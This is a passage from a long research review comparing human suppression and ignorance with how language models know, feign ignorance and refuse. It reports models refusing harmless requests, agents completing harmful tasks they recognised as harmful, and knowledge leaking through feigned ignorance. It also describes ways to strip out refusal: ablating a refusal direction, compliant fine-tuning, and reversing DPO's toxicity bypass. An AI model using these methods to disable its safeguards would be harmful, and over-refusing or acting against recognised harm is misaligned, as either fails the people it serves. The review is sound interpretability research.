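If suppression worked very well, it might eventually produce ignorance. Michael Anderson and Collin Green tested a version of this idea in 2001 with the *think/no-think* task. People learn pairs of words, such as "ordeal" and "roach", and then repeatedly see the first word of many of the pairs. For some pairs they have to recall the second word, and for others they have to keep it out of mind. The remaining pairs do not appear at this stage and serve as a baseline. Finally, everyone takes a surprise memory test on all the pairs.

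If people recall the suppressed words less often than the baseline words, lack of practice can't fully explain the loss, because they didn't practise the baseline words either. In one replication, *What Do We Really Know about Cognitive Inhibition?*, people recalled 91.8% of the words they had practised, 83.2% of the baseline words and 74.9% of the suppressed ones. Some experiments also test memory with a new hint, such as "insect" and the letter "r" for "roach". If the word is still harder to recall, suppression has probably weakened the memory itself and not just its link to the original hint, "ordeal".

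Clark, Todorovic and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval suppression*, pooled 500 results from 120 studies and found a memory loss of about 6% with either kind of hint. This is far more evidence than the slip experiments have, but there have been serious failures to replicate the effect. Bulevich, Roediger and colleagues, in *Failures to find suppression of episodic memories in the think/no-think paradigm*, failed to find it in three attempts. *Suppression-induced forgetting: a pre-registered replication of the think/no-think paradigm*, whose researchers fixed their plan in advance, tested 150 people online and found almost no effect (*d* = 0.03 with the old hints and 0.06 with new ones, where 0.2 counts as small). The online setting may have mattered, because experimenters have less control over people at home, and Liu, Hulbert and colleagues (2021), in *Task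 compliance predicts suppression-induced forgetting in a large sample*, found that forgetting depends on how well people follow the instructions.

Another experiment suggests that the effort to suppress may not cause the forgetting. *Intentional forgetting needs intentional remembering* reports a version of the task without the pairs that people had to recall. Its 40 volunteers showed no forgetting, while 39 others who did the usual task did. Recalling some words may interfere with memory for the rest, as learning a new phone number can make the old one harder to remember. The result needs repeating because the groups were small, but if it holds, the forgetting depends on recalling some words as well as suppressing others.

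The size of the effect matters more than its cause for distinguishing inhibition from ignorance. After many attempts to keep a word out of mind, people in the successful replication could still recall about three-quarters of the words they had suppressed. They had learned those word pairs only shortly before, whereas the grandfather has known the slur since his schooldays. Clark and colleagues found more forgetting with more repetitions, and more for personal memories than for words or pictures, so we can't rule out larger losses over a lifetime. Still, someone who has learned harmful material and regularly holds it back will probably keep nearly all of it, so a person who wants to be without the knowledge has to avoid learning it.

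### Sheltering children or teaching them

Parents and teachers who don't want to rely on a child's restraint may try not to draw her attention to some matters. A common example in American schools is the "colour-blind" approach to race, which plays down racial differences in the hope that people will treat each other equally. For *In Blind Pursuit of Racial Equality?* (2010), Apfelbaum, Pauker and colleagues gave some elementary-school pupils a colour-blind message and others a message that valued diversity, then tested whether the pupils recognised racial discrimination in events that included overt examples.

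The pupils who had received the colour-blind message were less likely to detect the overt discrimination and less likely to describe it in a way that would lead a teacher to step in. The second result matters because a teacher who wasn't there has to rely on what the child says.

The pupils in the colour-blind group were not ignorant of race. *Racial Color Blindness*, a review by psychologists, notes that people perceive race automatically, which makes real colour-blindness unlikely. The two groups differed in the attitude the researchers encouraged. Since the study compared two messages, some of the gap may also come from the diversity message making pupils more alert. The result fits the advice in *Filtering vs finetuning* to teach a child about racism, but it is weaker evidence than it seems for teaching children about a harm so that they can recognise it.

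Some pupils may instead have noticed the discrimination and preferred not to mention it. *Learning (Not) to Talk About Race*, an earlier study by Apfelbaum, Sommers and colleagues, gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. Children sorted people into categories, which was easier if they were willing to acknowledge race. Those aged 10 and 11 did worse than those aged 8 and 9, although they did better on a version that had nothing to do with race. The older children had the ability but held it back, which made them look less capable than the younger ones.

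A child who says nothing about an incident of racial discrimination may not have noticed it, or may have learned that it's impolite to talk about race. A teacher would want to know which, because a child who didn't notice needs to learn what discrimination looks like, while one who kept quiet out of politeness needs permission to talk about it. Together, the two studies suggest that teaching a learner to avoid a subject can make her a less useful witness, even if she understands the subject well.

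A learner kept from harmful material altogether would presumably be even worse at recognising it, as Plato feared of young judges. These studies can't confirm that, because a direct test would compare children who had learned about racism with children who had never come across the idea, and researchers can hardly arrange for a group of schoolchildren never to hear of it. The human evidence is therefore much better on what people do with forbidden knowledge than on how they would manage without it.

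## Can a language model know, be unaware or decline at all?

The grandfather believes the slur would hurt his neighbour and decides not to say it. Many critics deny that a language model believes or decides anything. If they are right, calling a model ignorant or restrained is a mistake, like calling a dictionary tactful because its editor left out the slurs.

The best-known version of this objection comes from Emily Bender and colleagues, who called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021. On their account, a model strings together pieces of language according to how such pieces combined in its training text, without reference to what they mean. A person who believes that a bottle contains poison keeps it away from children, and she changes her mind if the label turns out to be wrong. A model's output, on this view, depends only on text and not on what is in the bottle. Pretraining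 rewards predicting the likely next word whether or not it is true, so it rewards completing a chemistry lesson correctly in the same way as continuing a fairy tale.

On this view, a language model doesn't really decline requests either. It produces a stock apology by the same procedure as a recipe, because its developers made those words probable after certain requests. The model had no desire to answer, so it held nothing back. Saying that it knows the answer but declines to give it describes two probable strings of text as if a mind had chosen between them.

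Some people who build language models share these worries. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) describe a model they trained only on texts from 1800 to 1875. They warn that its "knowledge" and "ignorance" are metaphors for statistical patterns, and that such words can lead people to trust a model's output too much. But they also write that their model does not pretend to be unaware of the aeroplane, because it "cannot know" about it. They need some way to distinguish it from a modern model that has only been told to talk like a Victorian, and that difference is real even if "know" is a poor word for it.

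### Knowledge as a testable disposition

A *functional* reading keeps words such as "know" and "decline" but gives them a narrower meaning. A model knows a fact if training has disposed it to state or use the fact across many wordings and tasks, more reliably than chance would explain. It declines if it could produce some content in this way but also has a stable disposition not to do so in certain circumstances. Both claims can turn out to be false, so they are more than figures of speech.

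In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked two models to forecast the same events from the last three months of 2024. GPT-5.1's training data ended that September, while DeepSeek-V3.2's ran to about the end of the year. Forecasting error was measured by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on events that came after both models' training data. The natural explanation is that DeepSeek-V3.2 had learned the outcomes of many of the 2024 events in training.

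A model can read something in training and retain nothing usable, so a sceptic who replaced "knew" with "had read" would change the meaning. Knowledge in the functional sense is what the model retains, and researchers can sometimes measure it without asking the model anything. Luo and colleagues gave several models short descriptions of historical events and calculated how improbable the text was under each model, in bits per byte. For models trained only on old text, this figure rose for events from around their cutoff date onwards. There was no such rise for Llama 3.1, a modern model.

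The functional reading does not imply that a model is conscious, that it feels anything when it holds back, or that it deserves credit for refusing. Someone who reserves "belief" for conscious attitudes that respond to evidence can accept every result above and still say that models have no beliefs. The reading is easiest to defend for know-how, which von Wright already defined by success on most tries. It is harder to defend for declining, because Clarke's conditions for refraining include an intention and an awareness of not acting, and a disposition need not involve either.

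### The network and the character

A language model can continue a murderer's confession and then a nun's letter. The two characters would know different things and refuse different requests, so anyone describing what "the model" knows or declines may need to specify which character they mean.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues propose that we describe a chatbot as playing a role. This lets us talk about a character's beliefs and goals without attributing them to the underlying network. The role-play is more like improvised theatre than a scripted play, because the network does not start with one fixed character. At each point, many characters fit the conversation so far, and further text narrows the range.

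The *persona selection model* is a more specific hypothesis that a network learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training mostly selects one of them and refines it into the assistant. If so, a little training on one kind of refusal should affect how that character behaves in other situations.

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained to be helpful but not safe. They fine-tuned versions of it on 1,000 examples each. Half of the examples showed ordinary help, and the other half showed replies to harmful requests that followed one of four sets of written principles, such as consequentialist or duty-based ethics. In the narrow versions, the harmful requests dealt only with harassment or only with illegal acts, and the researchers removed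 any harassment example that involved weapons. The narrowly trained models still did significantly better than the original on a broad safety test and on categories missing from their training. The model trained on consequentialist replies also agreed more with consequentialist statements than with statements about duty.

These results suggest that training changed something more general than a list of forbidden topics. They do not establish that training selected a character, since a model might only learn to refuse anything that sounds bad. That explanation does not fully account for the answers about ethics, although those answers are only more text from the same model. The model was also small, and it was old by 2026.

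If the distinction between network and character holds, the question "Does the model know how to make this poison?" may have two answers, one for each. An actor playing Oedipus knows from the first scene that Oedipus has killed his father, though Oedipus doesn't know it yet. Similarly, a network might contain the recipe for a poison while the assistant character declines to give it or talks as if unaware of it. Another character the network can play, such as a chemist in a novel, might recite it.

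Unlike an actor, who can say what she really thinks after the play, the network has no obvious way to speak except through another character. When a user asks a chatbot what it knows, the answer therefore comes from a character that may be unaware of things the network knows. The network's knowledge matters for safety even if the assistant never reveals it, because the assistant may not be the only character that users meet. The definition of ignorance as being unable to produce the content "however anyone asks" therefore has to apply to the network and all the characters it can play.

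### Playing someone who does not know

A simple way to separate ignorance from refusal is to ask a model to play someone who knows less than it does. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2024) did this in *TimeChara*. They placed each of 14 characters from four series of novels at a particular moment in the story and told the models not to mention anything that happened later. Harry Potter in his first year at school, for example, should not know whom he will marry.

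GPT-4o gave a suitable answer to only 46% of questions about the character's future, compared with 90% of questions about past events at which the character was present. Ahn and colleagues added a step in which the model worked out where in the story an event belonged. If the event lay in the character's future, the model received a reminder not to reveal it. The success rate rose to 94.5%, so GPT-4o could usually withhold a future event once it had been identified as one.

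This kind of acting depends on the knowledge it hides. A model has to know that the wedding comes later to leave it out deliberately, so it might still give the wedding away, unlike a model that had never read the later books.

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, moved the test from novels to history. They collected 900 wars, battles and other events and first checked that Llama 3.3 could date each one. They then told it to answer as if its knowledge stopped at or before the year of the event, and asked whether the event had ever occurred. Llama gave the right answer, no, 72% of the time on average. This rose to 89.5% when the model first restated the cutoff and then recalled relevant facts with their dates. Because Llama had already dated every event, its wrong answers came from failing to suppress what it knew.

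More reasoning did not always help. On questions about how things would have gone without some later event, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 50.5% to 25.1% when it was told to think step by step. Asai and colleagues suspect that the reasoning brought later facts into the text, where they influenced the answer.

A model can easily feign ignorance of a battle, since denying that it took place takes a single word. Feigning ignorance is harder in forecasting, because knowledge of the outcome can affect a probability without appearing in the text. Li and colleagues told nine models to use only what they knew before January 2023 and gave them questions from forecasting tournaments. Some questions had been settled before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and the others were settled after the latest. The models forecast the first group better, as one would expect if they knew the outcomes.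 About 52% of this advantage remained under the instruction, though it should have vanished if the instruction had made the models behave as though they were ignorant. The instruction removed 91% of the advantage on business questions but only 33% on politics and international affairs, perhaps because the training data covered those events more heavily.

The written reasoning gave little sign of this. In the three models trained specifically to reason, 98.8% of the reasoning contained no reference to anything after the cutoff, yet these models kept a larger advantage than the other six. The network's knowledge can shape what a character does even while the character stays in role. Poor forecasts would also have been hard to interpret, because a model might only have been playing a bad forecaster.

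### Models that never read about later events

Researchers can decide what a model reads, though they could not keep schoolchildren from ever hearing of racism. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue that no prompt can fully remove a modern model's hindsight, just as a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement cannot forget the war that followed. Their team therefore trained a family of models, Ranke-4B, only on texts from before chosen dates. TimeCapsule (with a cutoff of 1875), Luo and colleagues' TypewriterLM (1913) and talkie (1930) were also trained this way.

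When Grigorian and Yaghoobian gave TimeCapsule the word "computer", it described an enlarged lung full of pus. They suggest that the model moved from computing to insurance tables, then to death statistics, and then to lung disease. That is possible, but a model with only 1.2 billion parameters might also simply drift off topic. When Luo and colleagues asked a TimeCapsule model about events from before 1875, it correctly dated and described none of them. Its failure to describe an aeroplane is therefore weak evidence about its cutoff, because it also failed to describe events that could have been in its training data.

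The conversational version of talkie is a better test. It correctly dated and described 34.5% of the events from before its cutoff and none of the 1,025 later ones. When the right year was not required, the figures were 53.3% and 0.9%. With the year required, TypewriterLM's best version scored 6.2% and 0.1%. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to periodicals that the archive had dated by their first volume, so later volumes got through the filter.

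Talkie's base model, which had no training in conversation, dated and described only 2.9% of the events from before its cutoff. Fine-tuning mainly gave the model practice in answering questions, though it may also have taught it a few facts, since it drew on encyclopedias and other reference books. Much of the difference between the base and fine-tuned models is probably knowledge that the base model already had but did not produce when asked. Researchers who test a network through only one character, or through none in particular, can mistake this failure to produce knowledge for ignorance.

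A language model that lacks information may guess confidently instead of admitting ignorance. David Duvenaud, one of talkie's makers, says the model is "basically" unaware that its knowledge stops in 1930. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that it predicted to one user that another world war would break out in 1936 and that the sun would have stopped shining by 1999. It also predicted that talking pictures would never replace silent films. In Ahn and colleagues' test, by contrast, the model reply for a young Harry Potter has him say that he doesn't know what the interviewer is talking about, so an admission of ignorance can be part of an act.

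Acted ignorance can also be more convincing than real ignorance. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave models 866 questions to answer as someone writing between 1831 and 1930 would have. On tasks such as writing a short passage for a particular magazine or a line of dialogue for a character, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7, GPT-6 Astra 71.4 and Talkie 32.9, on a scale where real texts from the period average 90. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra for a text from a given year, a program trained to date texts usually placed the result within four years of it. However, the modern models tended towards caricature, adding too many "thees" and "thous" and making women too pious.

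Talkie led on a different measure, which compares the probability a model gives to real answers from the period with the probability it gives to wrong or anachronistic ones. On questions about missing phrases and sentences, its base model preferred the real answer 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for a model of identical design trained on the modern web. Underwood and colleagues could not calculate these probabilities for the closed commercial models, so the comparison with GPT-6 Astra is incomplete. Only 62 of their questions test whether a model declines to answer what nobody at the time could have known. Still, the researchers suggest that the first plausible historical chatbots may come from models that reflect on what they know rather than from models kept naive. If they are right, a model's convincing show of ignorance is poor evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

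### Which conditions can a model meet?

Of the three conditions philosophers distinguish in people, ignorance has the clearest meaning for a model. A network is ignorant of some content if none of the characters it can play would reliably produce it, and its training data can help explain why. This definition doesn't require the network to have beliefs or a will. Talkie nearly meets it for most of the post-1930 events in Luo and colleagues' test, although a few leaks remain and nobody can try every character.

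In von Wright's weakest sense, a network shows restraint if it can produce a slur but does not while playing the assistant, even when it is only writing out a recipe. For something closer to Clarke's account, the network would need an internal state that represents what the request is for and causes the refusal. Researchers can look for such a state whether or not it should be called an "intention".

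The third condition, having no inclination, is only partly clear. We can measure a model's propensity to produce slurs by counting how often it does so when nobody has asked for them. But that count can't separate temperance from self-control in Aristotle's sense, because the difference depends on what a person wants. A model's probabilities may not settle the question either. If a network asked for a slur gives a 60% chance to a refusal and a 40% chance to the slur, on Shanahan and colleagues' view this might mean only that several characters still fit the conversation and that some of them would say the word without hesitation. We would need evidence of opposing processes within a single reply before comparing the model to the grandfather biting his tongue.

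## What happens inside a model when it declines?

A person who stops herself from saying a word may show signs of it in her skin or her timing. With a language model, researchers can record every number it computes between receiving a request and starting its reply, so they can look for the kind of internal state that refraining, in something like Clarke's sense, would require. They have mostly studied open models, whose developers publish the parameters, because outsiders can't examine the internal computations of closed ones.

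### Activations, directions, probes and steering

A language model processes text in a series of steps called *layers*, often a few dozen. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers called *activations* for every token, typically several thousand numbers long. Each token's list depends on all the tokens before it, so the list for the last token of a request can carry information about the whole request.

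Suppose a model represented each token with only two numbers. Two harmful requests produce (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two harmless ones produce (1, 2) and (3, 0). The averages are (5, 2) for the harmful requests and (2, 1) for the harmless ones. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 1), the *difference of means*. It points from the typical harmless request towards the typical harmful one, so we can use it as a harmfulness *direction*, a line along which harmfulness varies.

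We score a new request on this direction by multiplying its numbers by 3 and 1 and adding the results. A request at (4, 2) scores 12 + 2 = 14. The harmful average scores 17 and the harmless average scores 7, so a classifier with its cut-off halfway between them, at 12, would label the new request harmful. This kind of simple classifier is called a *probe*. Many probes learn their multipliers from labelled examples instead of taking them from averages. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt. Before the model writes a word, the probe estimates whether the model will refuse, and their system relies on the probe when its confidence is high.

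A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. *Steering* tests this by changing the activations and observing what the model does. Adding (3, 1) to the harmless request at (1, 2) moves it to (4, 3) and raises its score from 5 to 15. If the model then refuses a request it would otherwise have answered, the change caused the refusal. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) uses a single direction both to score activations, which tests whether harmfulness is readable, and to steer them, which tests whether it affects refusal.

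Researchers compare two directions by their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The directions (3, 1) and (−1, 3) are at right angles, so moving a request along one doesn't change its score on the other. Two unrelated directions are almost always nearly at right angles when each is a list of thousands of numbers. A low similarity is therefore weak evidence that two directions play different roles, and researchers also need to show that they have different effects.

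### One direction across many chat models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. At many points in each network, they averaged the model's internal activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Each difference is a direction in the space of possible activations, and they kept the one that best controlled refusal. Adding this direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. One version of Google's Gemma, asked for three health benefits of yoga, replied that it could not provide them because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". When the researchers removed the direction from the activations, the models refused far fewer harmful requests and otherwise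 worked much as before.

The second result resembles the counterfactual test because the intervention removed the restraint without teaching the models anything. It suggests that the refusals came from inhibition and the models already contained the information they went on to write.

In the yoga reply, the added direction may have made the model treat yoga as dangerous, or it may have made the model refuse and then produce a reason to match. Arditi and colleagues' data weren't enough to tell which, because the chat models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered most of the harmless ones. A direction that separated the two groups could therefore have represented harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of both.

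### Separating harmfulness from refusal

To tell harmfulness and refusal apart, researchers need requests where one occurs without the other. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless requests that it had refused. They did this for three chat models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama 3, for example, refused to answer "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", although a strangle is a trading strategy.

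Zhao and colleagues examined the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the reply. The latter is the last of a few markers that chat models receive after the request, which close the user's turn and open the assistant's. The models had processed the whole request by both positions, but their tendency to refuse was much weaker at the first. Zhao and colleagues therefore suspected that the models assess harmfulness by the end of the request and settle on a refusal while processing the markers.

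They tested this by looking at how the activations clustered. At each position, they found the centres of two clusters by averaging the activations for harmful requests that a model had refused and, separately, for harmless requests that it had answered. For each mismatched request, they then subtracted its cosine similarity to the second centre from its similarity to the first. A positive result placed the request with the refused harmful ones, and a negative result with the answered harmless ones.

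At the end of the request, harmful requests that a model went on to answer mostly fell in the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it went on to refuse mostly fell in the harmless one. Just before the reply, requests instead grouped by whether the model would refuse them. Zhao and colleagues also checked the neighbouring tokens, but only the last token of the request sorted both kinds of request by harmfulness in all three models. By this measure, the models tended to represent questions like the one about options as harmless but refused them anyway. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which wrongly refused requests lay among those that a model answered.

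Zhao and colleagues then extracted a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was only about 0.1. Steering Llama 3 along the harmfulness direction made it refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and steering it along the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. Since both directions can produce refusals, this experiment doesn't show that they do different things.

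### The inverted question

Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which recognising harm and refusing lead to different answers. They followed a request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, with a question about whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. "Certainly" is how a chatbot might begin a helpful answer, while "No" resembles a refusal. Steering that makes a request seem more harmful should produce "Certainly", whereas steering that only encourages refusal should produce "No".

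Without steering, the models generally answered "No" for harmless requests. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed many of these answers to "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction generally did not. For harmful requests, steering away from harmfulness changed "Certainly" to "No", while steering away from refusal did not.

This is causal evidence because the researchers altered the activations while keeping the words of each request the same, so the alteration must explain the change in the answers. The result also counts against the idea that the harmfulness direction is merely a weaker refusal direction, since a weaker refusal direction would have made "No" more likely.

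However, Zhao and colleagues applied the harmfulness direction only to the text before the added question, while they applied the refusal direction to the whole prompt, including the closing markers. The refusal direction therefore also acted at the point where the model was about to answer, and a push towards "No" there could have hidden a small change in the model's judgement of harm. A large change is unlikely, because the refusal direction had almost no effect when they applied it to the request alone.

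Replications have given mixed results. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model along a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of its judgements. In Llama 3.1, the first attempt reversed 23%, but a stricter test that compared the harmfulness direction with a random direction of the same size reversed none. The comparison matters because any large disturbance can change what a model writes. The causal evidence is therefore firmer for Qwen models than for Llama models.

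### Training a model to accept harmful requests

Fine-tuning can also separate recognition from refusal. Zhao and colleagues trained models on between 50 and 400 examples of harmful requests followed by compliant replies. The models began to accept harmful requests outside the examples, but the harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed. Adding the refusal direction still made the models refuse harmless requests, though slightly less often, so that direction also remained after training. The training seems to have changed how the models responded to harm much more than how they recognized it. More extensive training might affect recognition more, and whether training removes knowledge is a separate question.

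"Harmfulness" may also be too broad a name for what the original direction measures. Zhao and colleagues used the models' harmfulness scores to build a detector from about 200 examples. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, Qwen2's detector caught only 21.5% of sexual content and 39.5% of hateful content. Adding a small number of examples of the relevant kind, such as 50, raised these figures to 94.1% and 91.9%. The activations therefore already contained the information, but the first examples captured only part of it.

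One reason is that models represent different harms differently. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to the directions for other kinds of harm, compared with 0.89 for refusal directions. The model thus distinguished among harms at the end of the request, but its refusal directions just before the reply were much the same across harms.

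### Refusals before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning does not create refusal from nothing, since many base models already refuse harmful requests. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) put 200 harmful requests directly to three base models. The Qwen model refused 97.5% of them, the Llama model 47.5% and the Ministral model 29.5%. *SafeEvo* (2026) found refusal rates between 15% and 48% in the base models it tested.

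One objection is that these models had already been trained on many refusals. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, chatbot replies have spread across the web, and some developers add synthetic text or examples of instructions to the pretraining corpus. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* suggests that filtering and safety-oriented examples may explain its results. The safety reflections in *Beyond Safe Data* show that pretraining text can have this effect. The objection is especially plausible for the Qwen model, which refused nearly everything before its official safety training began.

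Some base models trained on text from before ChatGPT also refuse harmful requests, so chatbot text in training data is probably not the whole explanation. Their refusals are often clumsy, and some consist of statements like "I don't understand" or "I don't know how", which are common online. A base model given a dialogue between a user and an assistant may also predict a refusal because it fits the assistant's character. Such a refusal needs no special safety training, and it might disappear if a different character replaced the assistant.

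Reblitz-Richardson tracked how refusal developed in OLMo-3, an open model whose makers publish copies from many stages of training. The refusal direction in the base model had a similarity of 0.155 to the one in the finished chat model, which is above chance but low, and the similarity didn't grow over the last part of pretraining. The directions that separated moral from neutral text had nearly stopped changing by the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning turned them by about 40 degrees, and they then stayed nearly constant. OLMo-3 seems to have learned to recognise moral content in pretraining and to have acquired most of its refusal mechanism later.

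In some other models, fine-tuning may mostly have strengthened something already present in the base model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which refusal directions carried over between chat models and their base models.

### Is refusal more than one direction?

Joad and colleagues calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and other non-compliance in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The categories included hate speech, help with crimes and requests too incomplete to answer, so not all are refusals in the sense used here. In Gemma 2, the similarity between pairs of directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles, so a single direction could not represent them all.

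Even so, steering along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. As the models refused more harmful requests, they also refused more harmless ones. The main difference was in the wording of the refusals. Directions from requests that treated the model as human led it to stress that it was not human, while directions from safety requests led it to mention danger or illegality. Joad and colleagues explain this with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found a small core of features shared by all the categories, along with many specialised ones related to style or subject.

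*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reaches a compatible result in Gemma 2 by separating refusals of harmful requests from refusals to discuss the model itself. Interfering with one kind could leave the model refusing in the language of the other. *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, a forum post, describes two nearly perpendicular directions for two categories of harm and leaves open whether refusal is a single mechanism. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) contradicts the single-direction account more directly, concluding that the decision to refuse spreads over many dimensions. Most of this work can be consistent with Arditi and colleagues' finding, because one direction may be enough to switch refusal on even if refusal involves much else.

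The separation between harmfulness and refusal has held up better, although it varies by layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama 3.1 the two directions were closely aligned around the twelfth layer and separated in later ones. It reports a similar structure in five model families. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model in which the harm signal was strongest at layer 9, while the change that accompanied refusal kept growing until at least layer 18. The two were nearly at right angles throughout, which could explain why the model detected harm in several languages but refused unevenly across them. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) studied longer conversations and more cautiously calls the two representations "partially distinct".

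How often recognising harm leads to refusal also varies between models. In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards harmful interpretations of 100 ambiguous prompts. Qwen2.5 interpreted 96 of them as harmful, Mistral 74 and Llama 3.1 42. Qwen and Mistral refused more than 93% of the prompts they interpreted as harmful. Llama refused less than 10% of them and usually answered with a warning. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can recognise harm without refusing. Their figures support this for Llama, but in the other two models recognising harm nearly always led to refusal.

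Reblitz-Richardson found that refusal depended mainly on a narrow harm signal in OLMo-3 but drew on moral content more broadly in Llama 3.1. Disabling refusal hardly affected OLMo-3's accuracy in judging moral questions but lowered Llama's from 75% to about 60%. Refusal and moral judgement are therefore more entangled in Llama than the idea of two separate directions might suggest.

### Recognition without refusal

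A model can detect that a request is harmful and still comply. *SafeDepth* (2026) trained a probe that separated harmful from harmless prompts at layer 16 with a score of 0.946, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet changing the computation at a single later layer could reverse whether the model refused. Chua and colleagues found that models that had failed to detect harm in a request could still detect it in their own reply as they wrote it, though usually too late to stop.

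The same gap appears in behaviour. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents, which are models that operate a computer on a user's behalf. Agents that reasoned before acting carried out between 18% and 51% of the harmful tasks. In 81% to 89% of these cases, they had said the task should stop when researchers asked them about it separately. Some noted in their reasoning a possible safety problem and then confirmed the action.

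In the models tested, refusal usually occurs alongside recognition of harm, and in several of them, making a request seem more harmful makes refusal more likely. This is close to what Clarke's conditions seemed to require. But none of these experiments identified an inclination to comply that the model had to overcome, so they are not evidence of a struggle.

It is also unclear how far the results extend to larger models. Arditi and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, but they didn't separate harmfulness from refusal. Zhao and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold beyond the small models they used, and Joad and colleagues make no claim about models with 70 billion parameters or more. Chua and colleagues extended their analysis to two models with about 70 billion parameters, which is modest by 2026 standards.

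Models that reason before they reply may not settle on a refusal by the end of the prompt. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. When its reasoning began with an argument that a harmless request was harmful, the model refused all seven requests tested. Arguments that a harmful request was harmless also changed some of its decisions. For such a model, examining only the two positions that Zhao and colleagues studied would miss part of the process. Researchers would also have to track harmfulness and refusal through the reasoning.

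## Does training a model to decline make it forget?

Training a model to accept harmful requests changed its replies far more than its recognition of harm. Training a model to stop producing harmful text may likewise change its replies without removing the knowledge behind them. Researchers have looked for this remaining knowledge after ordinary safety training and after *unlearning*, which is further training meant to remove knowledge from a model.

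### What preference training does to toxic text

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) is an early case study of GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019. The researchers trained a probe on more than half a million online comments labeled for toxicity, then searched the network for components that pushed its activations in the probe's direction. They found many, and each made certain insults or obscenities more likely whenever the preceding text activated it.

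Next they applied *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a common method of safety training. DPO uses pairs of continuations of the same text, here one harmless and one toxic. It raises the probability of the harmless continuation and lowers that of the toxic one, relative to the original model. After training on about 6,000 pairs, the model's average score on an automated toxicity measure, tested with prompts chosen to provoke toxic replies, fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

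DPO had hardly changed the toxic components. It had made tiny changes throughout the network, which together shifted the network's activations so that they triggered these components less. Lee and colleagues describe the components as bypassed. A small internal adjustment, which taught the model nothing, returned the toxicity score to 0.458, so the model had kept the ability to write toxic text.

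After DPO, GPT-2, which is not a chat model, finished sentences more politely but did not refuse anything. Given the words "So I'm starting to think she's full of", the original model's most likely next word was an obscenity. After DPO, the same obscenity ranked third, behind "it" and "herself". This is a change in propensity, and it resembles having little inclination to swear more than holding back an urge to, although the obscenity was still one of the model's most likely next words.

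The bypass explains only part of the change. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) set the toxic neurons in several pre-DPO models to the activity levels they had after DPO. This produced only 2.5% to 24% of the full drop in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of the effect must involve other parts of the network. The result complicates the account of how DPO works but is not evidence that DPO deletes anything.

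### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) had already proposed a more general account of what fine-tuning might do to an unwanted ability: delete it, add a small transformation on top of it, or strengthen some other ability that the model then uses instead. To find out which happens, they studied small networks whose abilities they knew exactly.

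In one experiment, the researchers used a tool that writes a chosen program directly into a network's parameters. The program counted how often one letter, say *a*, occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned the network to count *b* instead, using strings in which the two counts always differed by the same amount. If *b* always occurs three more times than *a*, for example, the network can get every answer right by counting *a* and adding three.

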